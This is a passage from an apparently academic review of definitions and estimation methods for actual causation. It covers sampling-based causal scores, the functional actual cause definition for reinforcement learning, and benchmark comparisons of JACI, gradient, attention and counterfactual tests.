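If an exhaustive search takes too long, one can examine a random sample of the cases. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, propose a score based on this approach, called Probabilistic Causal Impact. They introduce it with an imaginary bank that rejects all women and checks the credit of men only. The bank refuses a loan to Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused. Good credit would not have helped her either, because the bank rejects all women. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan, while changing her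 credit does not. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, her gender is therefore the cause.

To compute the score, an analyst randomly draws a set of candidate causes, a set of variables to hold at their actual values, and alternative values for the candidates. The analyst then runs the model with the candidates unchanged and again with the alternative values, and rates how far the outcome persists in the first run and changes in the second. The score is the average of these ratings over many draws. The method works with continuous variables and with models that involve chance, and Urbaniak and colleagues have applied it to a deployed valuation model trained on millions of data points. Like Strobel and colleagues' method, it requires a causal model to start from.

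The average also lets some contingencies count for more than others. In one of their examples, someone drops a lit match far from a petrol station. The match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and starts a blaze. A yes-or-no definition treats this the same as dropping the match beside the pump. If the analyst gives freak circumstances like the squirrel's detour a low weight, the dropped match gets a lower score. But the analyst chooses the weights, and different weights can rank the same causes differently.

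On a test model that included preemption and overdetermination, the scores agreed with the definition of actual causation in all ten comparisons. Urbaniak and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the exact score is positive if and only if the candidate is an actual cause. But an analyst has only an estimate of that score from a finite number of draws. The Halpern-Pearl definition requires only one contingency that reveals the dependence, however unusual, and that contingency may be hard to detect in an average over many that don't reveal it. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs no less computation than enumeration in the worst case, and that they have no general way to tell in advance how many draws are enough.

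Sampling takes little computation when many contingencies reveal the same cause. In one benchmark, adding variables to a contingency that worked never stopped it from working, so the search could be limited to small contingencies with little loss of accuracy. But if 20 other variables can each be held fixed or left free, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations reveals the cause, 10,000 uniformly random draws have about a 1% chance of finding it.

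## A definition that discounts far-fetched alternatives: functional actual cause

Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, a single alternative value that changes the outcome is enough to make something a cause, however unlikely that value is. This was a problem for Chuck and colleagues, who wanted a definition for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to control something such as a robot. In their first example, a pusher, a block and an obstacle are on a line of positions from 0 to 100. The pusher always moves two units to the right and pushes any block in its path unless an obstacle stops it. The pusher starts at 49, the block at 50 and the obstacle behind them at 20, so the block ends up at 52.

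The pusher's position is a but-for cause of this result, because the block would have stayed at 50 if the pusher had been far away. The obstacle's position is also a but-for cause, because the block would not have reached 52 if the obstacle had been directly in front of it. This holds whether the obstacle is 30 metres away or 3 million, and in a room with a hundred obstacles, all hundred are causes. A robot that used these causes to decide what to track would have to track every object.

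In a second version, positions are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, the pusher is at 499 and the block is at 500. Only one of the obstacle's 1,001 possible positions, 501, would have changed the outcome, yet the obstacle is still a cause by itself. It counts as a cause for the same reason as the Queen of England, who could have watered the flowers. Chuck and colleagues look for large sets of states in which a variable makes no difference, rather than ranking worlds by normality.

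### Dividing up the states

A state here is a combination of values for all the variables except the outcome. The definition divides the set of all possible states into regions and labels each region with a set of variables X. Within a region, the variables in its label must be enough to determine the outcome. Formally, a region is an invariant preimage for X if, for any two states s and s′ in it,

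if s_X = s′_X, then f(s) = f(s′)

where s_X stands for the values that the variables in X have in state s, and f(s) is the outcome. The two states may differ in any of the other variables. In the pushing example, one large region contains the states where the obstacle is out of the way, and its label is the pusher alone. A much smaller region contains the states where the obstacle is in the way, and its label is the pusher and the obstacle. The labels describe a local causal graph, which shows which variables affect which in the present state.

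Given such a division, X = x is a functional actual cause of Y = y if four conditions hold:

- AC1 (fact): X = x and Y = y both actually happened.
- AC2(a) (necessity): some other value of X changes the outcome, possibly with a contingency held at its actual values.
- AC2(b) (sufficiency): the actual state lies in the region labelled X.
- AC3 (minimality): no other valid division of the states has a lower cost.

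The cost of a division is

L = Σ_k |I_k| × |b_k|

where |I_k| is the number of states in region k and |b_k| is the number of variables in its label. Each state therefore adds 1 to the cost for every variable in its label.

The first two conditions come from the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, but the third, AC3, is different. Halpern's version compares a candidate cause with its own parts on one occasion. The new version compares complete divisions of the state space, so we can't determine what caused the outcome in one state without determining it for all the others.

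### The mover and the obstacle

Chuck and colleagues apply the definition to a smaller example by exhaustive search, which they call Algorithm 0. A mover is at a position m from 0 to 3 and an obstacle is at a position o from 0 to 2, giving 4 × 3 = 12 states. The mover advances by one unless the obstacle is in the next position, so m′ = m + 1 if o ≠ m + 1, and m′ = m otherwise. The algorithm tries every division and labelling, discards those that break a condition, and keeps the one with the lowest cost.

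| Mover | Obstacle | Mover's next position | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | mover and obstacle |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | mover and obstacle |
| 0 | 0 or 2 | 1 | mover |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 | mover |
| 2 | 0, 1 or 2 | 3 | mover |
| 3 | 0, 1 or 2 | 4 | mover |

The obstacle is part of the cause only in the two states where it blocks the mover. Those states add 2 each and the other ten add 1 each, for a total of 14.

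Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the obstacle is a cause in six states, all those with the mover at 0 or 1, because in each some other position of the obstacle would have changed the outcome. The definitions also differ in the two blocked states, where changing either the mover's position or the obstacle's would change the outcome. The Halpern-Pearl definition therefore counts the two positions as separate causes, while the functional definition counts them as one cause with two parts.

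Exhaustive search is possible only in tiny examples. Two variables give four possible labels, counting the empty one, so there are 4¹² (about 17 million) ways to label 12 states. The whole-number pushing example has about a million states, and the number of ways to label them has some 600,000 digits. For larger environments, Chuck and colleagues use an algorithm called JACI to train a neural network to predict the labels.

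### When the cheapest answer is wrong

The division that costs 14 is not actually the cheapest one that meets the four conditions. An empty label can never satisfy necessity, so every state costs at least 1 and the total can't be lower than 12. Chuck and colleagues show a division that reaches 12:

| Mover | Obstacle | Mover's next position | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 2 | 1 | obstacle |
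| 1 | 1 | 2 | obstacle |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | obstacle |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | mover |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | mover |
| 2 | 0, 1 or 2 | 3 | mover |
| 3 | 0, 1 or 2 | 4 | mover |

When the mover advances from 0 to 1 with nothing in its way, this table lists the obstacle as the only cause. When the obstacle stops the mover at 0, the table lists only the mover. These results are absurd, but they satisfy the conditions. In the obstacle's region, an obstacle at 2 always occurs with a next position of 1, and an obstacle at 0 or at 1 appears only once. States that would contradict one another are in different regions.

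Chuck and colleagues add two adjustable thresholds to exclude such divisions. α₀-sufficiency requires that, with the candidate cause kept at its actual value, the outcome change in at most a fraction α₀ of all combinations of values for the remaining variables. α₁-necessity requires that the outcome change for at least a fraction α₁ of the candidate's possible values. If α₀ is 0, the first condition is direct sufficiency. If α₁ is one divided by the number of possible values, a single alternative is enough, as in the Halpern-Pearl definition.

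Suppose the mover and the obstacle are both at 0. Holding the mover fixed and trying all three obstacle positions changes the outcome in one case out of three. Holding the obstacle fixed and trying all four mover positions changes it in three cases out of four. A threshold between 1/3 and 3/4 therefore allows only the mover as a cause in this state. Applying the same calculation to all 12 states, with no contingency, gives the following results.

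| α₀ | Lowest cost | The obstacle's role |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 18 | part of the cause in all six states where it could have blocked the mover |
| from 1/3 to just under 1/2 | 14 | part of the cause only in the two states where it does |
| from 1/2 to just under 3/4 | 13 | the only cause when it stops the mover at 1 |
| 3/4 or more | 12 | several tied answers, including the absurd one |

Chuck and colleagues used α₀-sufficiency without α₁-necessity, and they do not report the value of α₀. The value matters because one that works for the mover can fail in other cases. In another of their examples, a rocket launches if either of its two thrusters fires, unless a bird is at one particular position out of 1,001, where it knocks out the wiring. Suppose both thrusters fire and the bird is somewhere else, so the rocket launches. They write that the cause under the functional definition is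 the two thrusters together, whereas the Halpern-Pearl definition also counts the bird's position.

But a label with both thrusters has a cost of 2, and a label with only the bird has a cost of 1. The bird satisfies necessity, because moving it to the bad position stops the launch. If the bird stays where it is, only one of the four thruster settings (both off), or 1/4 of them, changes the outcome. Any α₀ of 1/4 or more therefore makes the bird the sole cause of the launch, including every value that gives the right table for the mover. An α₁ slightly above 1/1,001 would exclude the bird. Without such an α₁, the cost favours any single but-for cause, however far-fetched, over overdetermined causes, which need several variables in the label.

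The appendix also gives a second wording of α₀-sufficiency, as a limit on the share of the candidate's possible values at which the other variables can make a difference. With α₀ at 3/4, this version gives the right table for the mover and no longer allows the bird as the sole cause of the launch. It allows the two thrusters together, but also one thruster together with the bird, at the same cost. It fails for an exclusive-or, where Chuck and colleagues report that each input is a cause by itself. Under this version neither could be, because the other input always makes a difference.

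### Between weak and direct sufficiency

Under weak sufficiency, the other variables obey their own equations. Functional sufficiency also requires the actual state to lie in the region labelled X. The outcome must then be the same in every other state in that region with X at its actual value, but it may differ in states outside the region.

Chuck and colleagues prove that functional and direct sufficiency coincide when the region includes every possible state in which X has its actual value. In the table with a cost of 14, the mover's region at 2 includes all three obstacle positions, so being at 2 is both functionally and directly sufficient for moving to 3. The mover's region at 0 includes the obstacle at 0 and at 2 but not at 1, so being at 0 is functionally but not directly sufficient for moving to 1. A candidate's place on this scale depends on the boundaries of its region, which the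 cost determines.

### Verdicts on eight textbook examples

Chuck and colleagues ran the exhaustive search on eight standard examples and report that it agrees with most of the established verdicts.

| Example | What happened | Cause found |
|---|---|---|
| Forest fire | April rain prevented a fire in May, and storms in June started one | April rain and June storms together |
| Gang execution | a gang leader and a gang member both shot the victim | the leader |
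| Halt and charge | a major and a sergeant both ordered a charge, and the major's orders take precedence | the major's order |
| Railway switch | a switch sent a train along one of two tracks to the same station | the track or the lack of a breakdown, never the switch |
| AND | both inputs were 1 | either input alone |
| OR | both inputs were 1 | both inputs together |
| Exclusive or | the inputs were equal, so the output was 0 | either input alone |
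| Rock throwing | Suzy and Billy both threw, and Suzy's rock hit first | Suzy's throw or her rock's hitting |

In the rock-throwing case, more than a dozen divisions tie for the lowest cost. None of them makes Billy's throw a cause when both children throw, because his throw fails the necessity condition. That condition is unchanged from the Halpern-Pearl definition, so the new parts of the definition don't explain this correct result.

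Ties also mean something different from a list of several Halpern-Pearl causes. For an AND gate with both inputs at 1, A and B are each a cause at the same time under the Halpern-Pearl definition. The search instead finds two divisions that each cost 5, one with A as the cause in that state and the other with B. A functional actual cause is defined relative to one division, so A is a cause under the first but not the second, and the definition favours neither division. For the exclusive-or, the lowest-cost divisions work like the absurd table for the mover. The output always depends on both inputs, but a division can put the states with output 0 in A's region and those with output 1 in B's, and each state then costs only 1.

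Two of the agreements are weaker evidence than they seem. The railway model has one variable for the track, and in that model the modified Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't count the switch as a cause either. The harder version, with a separate variable for each route, is not among the eight. For the gang execution, Chuck and colleagues cite a review by Rosenberg and Glymour as agreeing that the leader is the cause, but under this verdict the gang member who also shot the victim has no causal role. Beckers objects more generally to judging definitions this way, because "there are too many examples and even more intuitions" for agreement with them to settle the matter.

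### Does it refine actual causation or replace it?

The definition can reasonably be called a refinement. Because it keeps the necessity condition, every functional actual cause contains at least one cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. It also leaves the causal model unchanged, as normality does in Halpern and Hitchcock's account. In that account, the model represents the dependencies that one could test by intervening, while the normality ranking represents norms and context and does not affect which counterfactuals are true. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they accept that the ranking makes actual causation partly subjective, and they regard the causal model as its objective core. If a theory of actual causation can include a hand-made ranking of worlds, it is hard to see why it could not include one based on numbers of states.

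The difficulty is that the number of states depends on how someone describes the situation. Chuck and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that repeats whatever its user types. An engineer can take any of 1,000 actions, one of which crashes the chatbot. The user types something offensive, the engineer does something harmless, and the chatbot repeats the offensive text. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the engineer's action is a cause by itself, since crashing the chatbot would have prevented the output. Chuck and colleagues consider this far too strong, because almost none of the engineer's other options would have changed the output.

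Suppose we describe the engineer as having two options, crashing the chatbot or leaving it alone. Half of these options would have changed the output. With α₀ at 0.4, which gives the right table for the mover, the user's input is no longer sufficient by itself and the engineer becomes part of the cause. With 1,000 actions and the same threshold, the user's input is the only cause. The Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same result under both descriptions of the event.

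Weighting states by how likely they are would remove this problem, because the probability of a crash would not depend on how finely we divided the harmless actions. Chuck and colleagues leave that to future work and treat all states as equally likely. Probabilities would still miss part of what people mean by normal. If it was the engineer's job to shut the chatbot down when it became offensive, most people would hold the engineer partly responsible, even if engineers rarely do this. Unlike a count of states, Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking can represent such a duty, as it represents the neighbour's promise to water the flowers.

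For these reasons, functional actual cause is better understood as a definition of local dependence than as a refined account of what caused a particular event. A robot learning which objects to watch needs to know when an obstacle matters across the situations it is likely to meet, so a definition that depends on the whole state space suits it. The definition is less suited to assigning responsibility for one event, because its result changes with the number of things that might have happened instead.

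We can discard irrelevant connections without checking every state. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defines a cause by simplifying the causal model relative to the actual values of all its variables, then checking whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause in the simplified model. In the rock-throwing case, we can remove the connection from Billy's hit to the bottle, and the shattering then depends on Suzy's throw.

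Chuck and colleagues posted their definition in April 2024. In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) call its search over all states intractable and instead compare what happened with what would have happened if the object had not been there. Removing the obstacle at 20 does not affect the push, so by this test the obstacle is not a cause. They also return to Halpern's form of minimality, which compares a candidate cause only with its own parts.

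## Attention, counterfactual and gradient tests measured against known causes

Chuck and colleagues tested how well JACI (Joint Optimization for Actual Cause Inference) estimates functional actual causes by comparing it with three proxy tests that need less computation, on nine tasks with known answers. The proxies were thresholded attention, counterfactual difference, and the gradient, which measures how fast a network's output changes as one input changes slightly. JACI made the fewest errors on every task, while attention and counterfactual difference often did little better than guessing. But the tasks define "cause" differently from the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which accounts for at least some of the errors.

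### How JACI learns which variables matter

JACI learns from recorded states and outcomes, without access to the true equations. It trains two networks together. One of them, h, reads the whole state and gives every variable a number between 0 and 1. These numbers work as a mask, in which 0 hides a variable and 1 shows it. The other network, f, predicts the outcome from whatever the mask lets through. For recorded states sᵢ with outcomes yᵢ, training minimises

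Σᵢ ( |h(sᵢ)| + β‖f(sᵢ, h(sᵢ)) − yᵢ‖ )

Here |h(sᵢ)| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of variables shown, and β sets the weight of f's prediction error. Hiding a variable lowers the loss only if f can still predict the outcome without it. Since h produces a new mask for each state, it can hide an obstacle across the room and show one that is in the way. After training, a variable counts as a cause if its mask value exceeds 0.99.

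Training can easily go wrong, because the networks may end up hiding everything or showing everything and then cannot recover. Chuck and colleagues therefore alternate between training the two networks, start h at a tenth of f's learning rate, and adjust β as the prediction error changes. They explain that hiding variables is counterproductive while f still predicts badly. But their formula makes β smaller when the error is large, which in the objective above would encourage more hiding. Their explanation matches the formula only if the adjusted weight applies to the mask term.

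JACI looks for the smallest set of variables that predicts the outcome. It does not check the but-for condition that functional actual cause shares with the Halpern-Pearl definition, because it never changes a variable to see whether the outcome changes. Chuck and colleagues avoided such changes because f's predictions for invented states could be wrong and make training unstable. Instead, they used a network design that they expect to favour variables whose values make a difference.

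Because f can tell which variables h has hidden, the mask itself can carry information. The absurd table for the mover, which listed the obstacle as the only cause of an unobstructed move, relied on the same loophole, because knowing which region a state belonged to helped determine the outcome. The loophole matters less when outcomes are continuous, since a few yes-or-no choices can't encode them exactly.

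### Three rival tests

Each rival test starts with a network f(s) that predicts the outcome from all the variables. The test then computes a score for variable i and counts i as a cause if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

The gradient test uses the size of the derivative:

‖∂f(s)/∂sᵢ‖₁ > τ

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values. The test comes from *ELDEN* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2023), which uses it to help a robot notice new interactions between objects. *ELDEN* presents it as a but-for test that considers only values close to the actual one. Its version uses the derivative of the probability of what actually happened next. Training penalizes large derivatives so that the network does not become sensitive to inputs it doesn't need. An on/off variable has no nearby values, so *ELDEN* trains the network on blends of pairs of examples.

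The attention test averages the attention on input i over all H heads:

(1/H) Σₖ aᵢᵏ > τ

The heads tended to spread their attention evenly over the inputs, so Chuck and colleagues added a training penalty to concentrate it.

For counterfactual difference, they replace variable i with N random values, one at a time, and leave the other variables alone. If s⁽ⁿ⁾ is the state after the nth replacement, the printed formula is

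(1/N) Σₙ ‖f(s⁽ⁿ⁾)‖₁ > τ

This averages the size of the output rather than how much the output changes. If the output is 0.9 whatever value variable i takes, the variable scores 0.9 despite having no effect. A variable that moves the output between −0.1 and 0.1 scores at most 0.1. The paper also describes two more sensible measures. The main text refers to the variance of the output across the replacements, and the appendix refers to the output's average distance from the observed outcome. Chuck and colleagues don't say which version produced their results.

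They credit this test to Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. That paper generates counterfactual data by swapping parts of recorded events that did not affect each other. But it determines which parts affected each other by thresholding either attention or an estimate of the gradient, not by random replacement.

### The tasks and the error rates

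Seven of the nine tasks are versions of an artificial system called Random Vectors. Each variable is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, usually four of them. The outcome Y always depends on a passive variable p, but it depends on the candidate cause a only when a gate is open:

Y = c₁Cp if D[a, p] ≤ t
Y = c₂(Aa + Bp) if D[a, p] > t

A, B, C and D are fixed matrices, c₁ and c₂ are scaling constants, and [a, p] is the two lists joined. In the benchmark, a counts as a cause of Y exactly when the gate is open. Chuck and colleagues generated 100,000 states for each version and kept 10,000 for testing. The variables have no positions in space, so a method can't succeed by assuming that nearby variables interact.

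The other two tasks are simple games. In 2D Pushing, a pusher moves at random in a square area with a block, a target and three obstacles, and the outcome is the block's next position. In Mini-Breakout, a ball bounces off a paddle and three bricks, and the outcome is the ball's next position. The simulator records which objects interact, and these records serve as the ground truth. Interactions occur in under 10% of steps in 2D Pushing and under 1% in Mini-Breakout, so Chuck and colleagues resampled the test states to make about half of them contain an interaction.

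The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The last column is the error from always giving the single answer that is wrong least often.

| Task | JACI | Gradient | Attention | Counterfactual difference | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate (1-in) | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 | near 50 |
| Two candidates (2-in) | 2.6 | 27 | 50 | 42 | near 50 |
| Three candidates (3-in) | 4.5 | 41 | 47 | 44 | near 50 |
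| Candidates in a chain (3-chain) | 9.3 | 46 | 46 | 47 | near 50 |
| Three candidates sharing one gate (3-m-in) | 2.0 | 17 | 50 | 44 | near 50 |
| One candidate with 20 numbers (d-20) | 7.7 | 8.0 | 43 | 45 | near 50 |
| One candidate, rarely a cause (τ-1) | 0.2 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 | under 10 |
| 2D Pushing | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 | unclear |
| Mini-Breakout | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 | unclear |

In the first six tasks, the gate is open in roughly half the states, so guessing is wrong about half the time. Attention is wrong 43% to 50% of the time, and counterfactual difference 42% to 47%. The gradient test does well with one candidate, but with three separate ones its accuracy is close to that of guessing.

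In the seventh task, the candidate is a cause in fewer than 10% of states, so answering "no" every time gives an error below 10%. Attention's 9.9% error is therefore not a large improvement on 48%, since an attention threshold so high that nothing passes would do at least as well. Counterfactual difference, at 7.7%, may or may not beat always answering "no", depending on exactly how often the candidate is a cause, which Chuck and colleagues do not report. They also write that lowering t makes the gate open less often, but under the printed equation it would open more often. If the equation is right and the gate is nearly always open, answering "yes" every time gives the same low error.

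The error rate from guessing is harder to estimate for the games, because each state has several candidate causes. Half the test states contain an interaction. In Mini-Breakout, the paddle and the three bricks can all affect the ball, usually one at a time. If the error rate covers all four, always answering "no" would be wrong about 12.5% of the time. Attention's 16% would then be worse than that, and the gradient test's 10% only slightly better.

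Chuck and colleagues gave the rival tests an advantage by using the true answers to set their thresholds. For the gradient test, they took the midpoint between the average scores of the true causes and the true non-causes, which nobody could do with real data. They still found it difficult to set one threshold for several causes with effects of different sizes. On the other hand, they designed most of the tasks as well as the winning method, JACI, which needed careful tuning. On the chain task, JACI's error was 9.3%, with a margin of 7.6 points, and they could not explain why it did worse there.

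### What a threshold on attention can express

The softmax function limits how many causes thresholded attention can identify, regardless of how the network is trained. Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, even when averaged over several heads. If k inputs each have a weight above τ, their total exceeds kτ but is at most 1, so k < 1/τ. A threshold of 0.3 therefore allows at most three causes, and a threshold of 0.5 allows at most one.

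Lowering the threshold creates a different problem. Among n inputs, the largest attention weight is always at least 1/n, so with any threshold below 1/n, the test labels at least one input a cause in every state. This does no harm if one of the inputs really is always a cause, as the passive variable is in Random Vectors, because attention can go to that input when the gate is closed. Without such an input, the test gives a false positive whenever no input is a cause.

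Chuck and colleagues started from a threshold of 1/n, which is 0.5 for the two inputs a and p. Attention weights sum to 1, so unless the two weights are exactly equal, one input passes and the other fails, and the test can't report that both matter. They also tried other thresholds, without much success. The fixed sum can't explain all of the errors, because both inputs could pass a threshold of 0.3.

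An input's attention weight also depends on how many other inputs there are. Two inputs with equal scores get a weight of 0.5 each. If eight more inputs with the same score are added, all ten get 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the original two no longer count as causes, even if nothing about them has changed.

The effect of a small change to an input shows what the weight does measure. Suppose a head's output is o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value of input j and sⱼ is now its attention score. If the input changes slightly and the query stays the same, the output changes by

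do = aⱼ [ dvⱼ + (vⱼ − o) dsⱼ ]

The first term in the brackets is the change in the input's value. The second is the effect of the input gaining or losing attention, which depends on how far its value is from the current output. If all the values are equal, then vⱼ = o and the second term is zero, so how the head distributes its attention doesn't affect the output.

The expression is proportional to aⱼ, so a small change to an input with almost no attention has almost no effect. A large change can still have a large effect. Suppose input A has a score of 5 and a value of 0, and input B has a score of −5 and a value of 1. Softmax gives B a weight of about 0.000045, so the output is almost exactly 0. Replacing B with an input that has the same value but a score of 10 raises both the weight and the output to 0.993. B's original state was therefore a but-for cause of the output being near 0,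 even though B received almost no attention. The gradient test would miss B too, because the slope at its original score is tiny.

Chuck and colleagues argue that an input with zero attention has no effect on the output. This holds for removing the input (deleting B in the example changes the output by only 0.000045) but not for replacing it, because the replacement may attract attention that the original did not. Softmax weights are also never exactly zero, although some networks use "hard" attention, which switches inputs off completely.

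Whether missing B is an error depends on the definition of actual causation. B resembles the distant obstacle in the pushing example, which is a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition but usually not under functional actual cause. In this respect, low attention to B is closer to the functional definition.

### An open gate is not the same as an actual cause

The same question affects the benchmark's true answers. Random Vectors counts a as a cause if the gate is currently open. But the gate's position depends partly on a, so replacing a can open a closed gate and change the outcome. The benchmark then labels a as not a cause, although it is one under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

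A version with single numbers shows the problem. Let a and p each lie between −1 and 1, and let the gate depend only on a:

Y = p if a ≤ 0
Y = (a + p)/2 if a > 0

Suppose a = −0.5 and p = −0.8. The gate is closed, so Y is −0.8 and the benchmark's answer is "not a cause". If a had been 0.6, the gate would have been open and Y would have been (0.6 − 0.8)/2 = −0.1. So a = −0.5 is a but-for cause of Y = −0.8, with no other variable held fixed. Adding the gate to the model as a separate variable doesn't change this result, because the definition still allows the gate to change when a changes.

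In a second state, let a = 0.5 and p = 0.2. The gate is open, Y is 0.35, and a is a cause by both standards. We can run the counterfactual test in both states with the exact equations, so no errors come from a learned network. The last row below gives the average distance between the observed outcome and the outcomes when a takes random values between −1 and 1.

| | Gate closed | Gate open |
|---|---|---|
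| Candidate a | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Passive variable p | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Outcome Y | −0.8 | 0.35 |
| Benchmark's answer for a | not a cause | cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl definition | cause | cause |
| Average change under random replacement | 0.325 | 0.138 |

Any threshold low enough to count *a* as a cause in the open state also counts it as one in the closed state, so the test must get at least one of the benchmark's answers wrong, even when the equations are known exactly. A threshold of 0.1 gives the same answers as the Halpern-Pearl definition in both states, but one of them is an error by the benchmark's standard.

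The variance version of the test has a more basic problem, which is that it replaces a with random values before measuring anything and never compares the results with what actually happened. For a given p, its score is therefore the same whether a was −0.5 or 0.5, and so is the printed formula's. The gate's state in this example depends only on a, so neither version can match the benchmark's answers better than guessing would.

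In the real benchmark, p also helps to open the gate, so it gives these versions some information about whether the gate opens. But suppose that a and p matter equally and the gate opens when a + p > 0. A test that ignores a's actual value would do best by predicting "open" whenever p is positive. That prediction is wrong when a has the opposite sign from p and is larger in size, so even the best such test would have an error of 25% if both numbers are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

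A program that applied the modified Halpern-Pearl definition perfectly would also score badly. In the one-number example, every state has some alternative value of a that changes the outcome, so the program would always output "cause". If the gate is open half the time, that output would be wrong in half the states. An error near 50% on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a test fails to track actual causation in the Halpern-Pearl sense.

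The gradient test fits the benchmark's standard much better. In the example, the slope of Y with respect to a is 0 when the gate is closed and 1/2 when it is open, so any threshold between the two gives every answer correctly. Pitis and colleagues define their true answers the same way, counting one variable as locally dependent on another if the gradient, where it exists, is not zero. JACI also fits, because the smallest set of variables that predicts the outcome is p alone when the gate is closed and both variables when it is open.

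Chuck and colleagues blame the counterfactual test's poor results mainly on the learned network. A network trained on recorded data may predict badly when given values it hasn't seen, and random replacement can create impossible situations, such as a ball inside a brick. They add that a good threshold can vary from one training run to the next. These problems probably matter a good deal in Mini-Breakout. They are less obviously the main cause of the poor results in Random Vectors, where every episode starts from random values in the same range as the replacements, although some combinations may still be rare.

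These explanations have different remedies. More data or a better network should help if the network's predictions are at fault. But if the test and the benchmark use different definitions of a cause, a better network will only make their results differ more reliably. Running the test on the true equations instead of the learned network would show how much each problem contributes. This would be easy for Random Vectors, whose equations are known, but Chuck and colleagues do not report doing it.

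### Invariance, necessity and minimality

Chuck and colleagues compare methods by three properties from their definition: necessity, minimality and invariance. Invariance means that the other variables make no difference within some set of states. Besides gradients and attention, they consider Granger-style methods, which check whether adding one variable improves the prediction of another, and physical rules, such as treating contact as a cause.

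| Method | Invariance | Necessity | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional actual cause | any set of states | any alternative value | across all states |
| Gradient | nearby states | nearby values | penalty on large gradients |
| Attention | any set of states | not addressed | encouraged by the network's design |
| Granger-style methods | one pair of variables at a time | one pair at a time | none |
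| Physical rules | chosen by hand | chosen by hand | from physical laws |

The comparison doesn't include random replacement, but it's clear from how the method works where it would fit. It tests necessity, though it detects a change only if it is large or frequent enough to affect an average. It doesn't test invariance or minimality. Attention, by contrast, doesn't address necessity.

None of the methods that use less compute has a counterpart to the contingency in the Halpern-Pearl definition. Chuck and colleagues consider this acceptable because their tasks predict only one step ahead, and they say preemption does not arise within a single step. But overdetermination can. If the pusher drives the block against two side-by-side obstacles, either of which would stop it alone, a test that replaces one variable at a time identifies neither as a cause.

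### How the tests do on other benchmarks

Attention's 48% error with one candidate depended on the setup. In their 2025 paper, Chuck and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a million states, ten times as many as before, and a slightly different gate equation, and attention got only 4.8% wrong. They had earlier suggested that a shortage of training data might explain why the heads failed to distinguish between inputs. The new result fits that suggestion but doesn't prove it, because the task and the training had also changed.

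The table gives error rates from the 2025 comparison, with interactions reweighted to make up half of the test data. In the physical tasks, the true answers come from contacts between objects.

| Task | JACI | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Two candidates | 2.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Six candidates | 27.3 | 40.2 | 35.4 |
| Two colliding shapes | 15.3 | 13.7 | 28.6 |
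| Six colliding shapes | 30.6 | 24 | 18.4 |
| Air hockey | 16.9 | 47.5 | 39.8 |
| Robot arm pushing a block | 6.2 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 19.7 | 34.6 | 21.8 |

JACI no longer always makes the fewest errors. With six colliding shapes, it makes the most of the three tests and attention makes the fewest. The gradient test also depends on the simple form of the equations. When Chuck and colleagues made the one-candidate relationship nonlinear, the test's error rose from 4.5% to 32.5%. A threshold is easy to choose in a linear system because the slope is the same in every state where the gate is open. In a nonlinear system, the slope can be steep in one state and nearly flat in another, even if the candidate matters in both.

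Pitis and colleagues also had good results with attention. In a world of colliding shapes, they multiplied the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each object affected the others, and they report that this nearly solved the task. They chose a threshold of 0.05 by checking it against true answers from the simulator. In a version of Pong, where they had no such answers, they picked 0.02 by inspection.

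Hu and colleagues compared the tests independently, in two household tasks on a grid and a cooking task for a robot arm. At most 3% of the possible dependencies were active at any moment, so a test that never reported a dependency would have been at least 97% accurate. They therefore used two measures on which such a test scores poorly. ROC AUC is the probability that a true dependency gets a higher score than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. F1 combines the share of reported dependencies that are real with the share of real dependencies that the test finds. They calculated F1 at the threshold that maximized it.

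The comparison also included an information measure and a learned mask. The information measure compares how probable the outcome is with and without a variable in the network's input. The mask hides as many inputs as possible while the network still predicts well, which is the basic idea behind JACI. Each cell gives the ROC AUC followed by F1.

| Test | Thawing food | Washing a car | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
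| Gradient | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.25 |
| Attention | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.22 |
| Information | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.28 |
| Learned mask | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.08 |

The gradient test has the highest ROC AUC in all three tasks, but a different test has the highest F1 in each. On the cooking task, attention ranks dependencies hardly better than chance, and no test identifies them well. On the car-washing task, penalizing large gradients raised the gradient test's ROC AUC from 0.54 to 0.78, but Chuck and colleagues found no significant improvement from the same kind of penalty in their 2024 comparison.

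The learned mask scored exactly at chance in all three tasks. This was not a test of JACI, which appeared a year later with a different network design, alternating training and an adjustable penalty. But the result suggests that JACI's low error rates depend a good deal on these details, and that hiding inputs to see which ones a network can do without is not enough on its own to identify causes.

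## Reading object interactions from attention in learned world models

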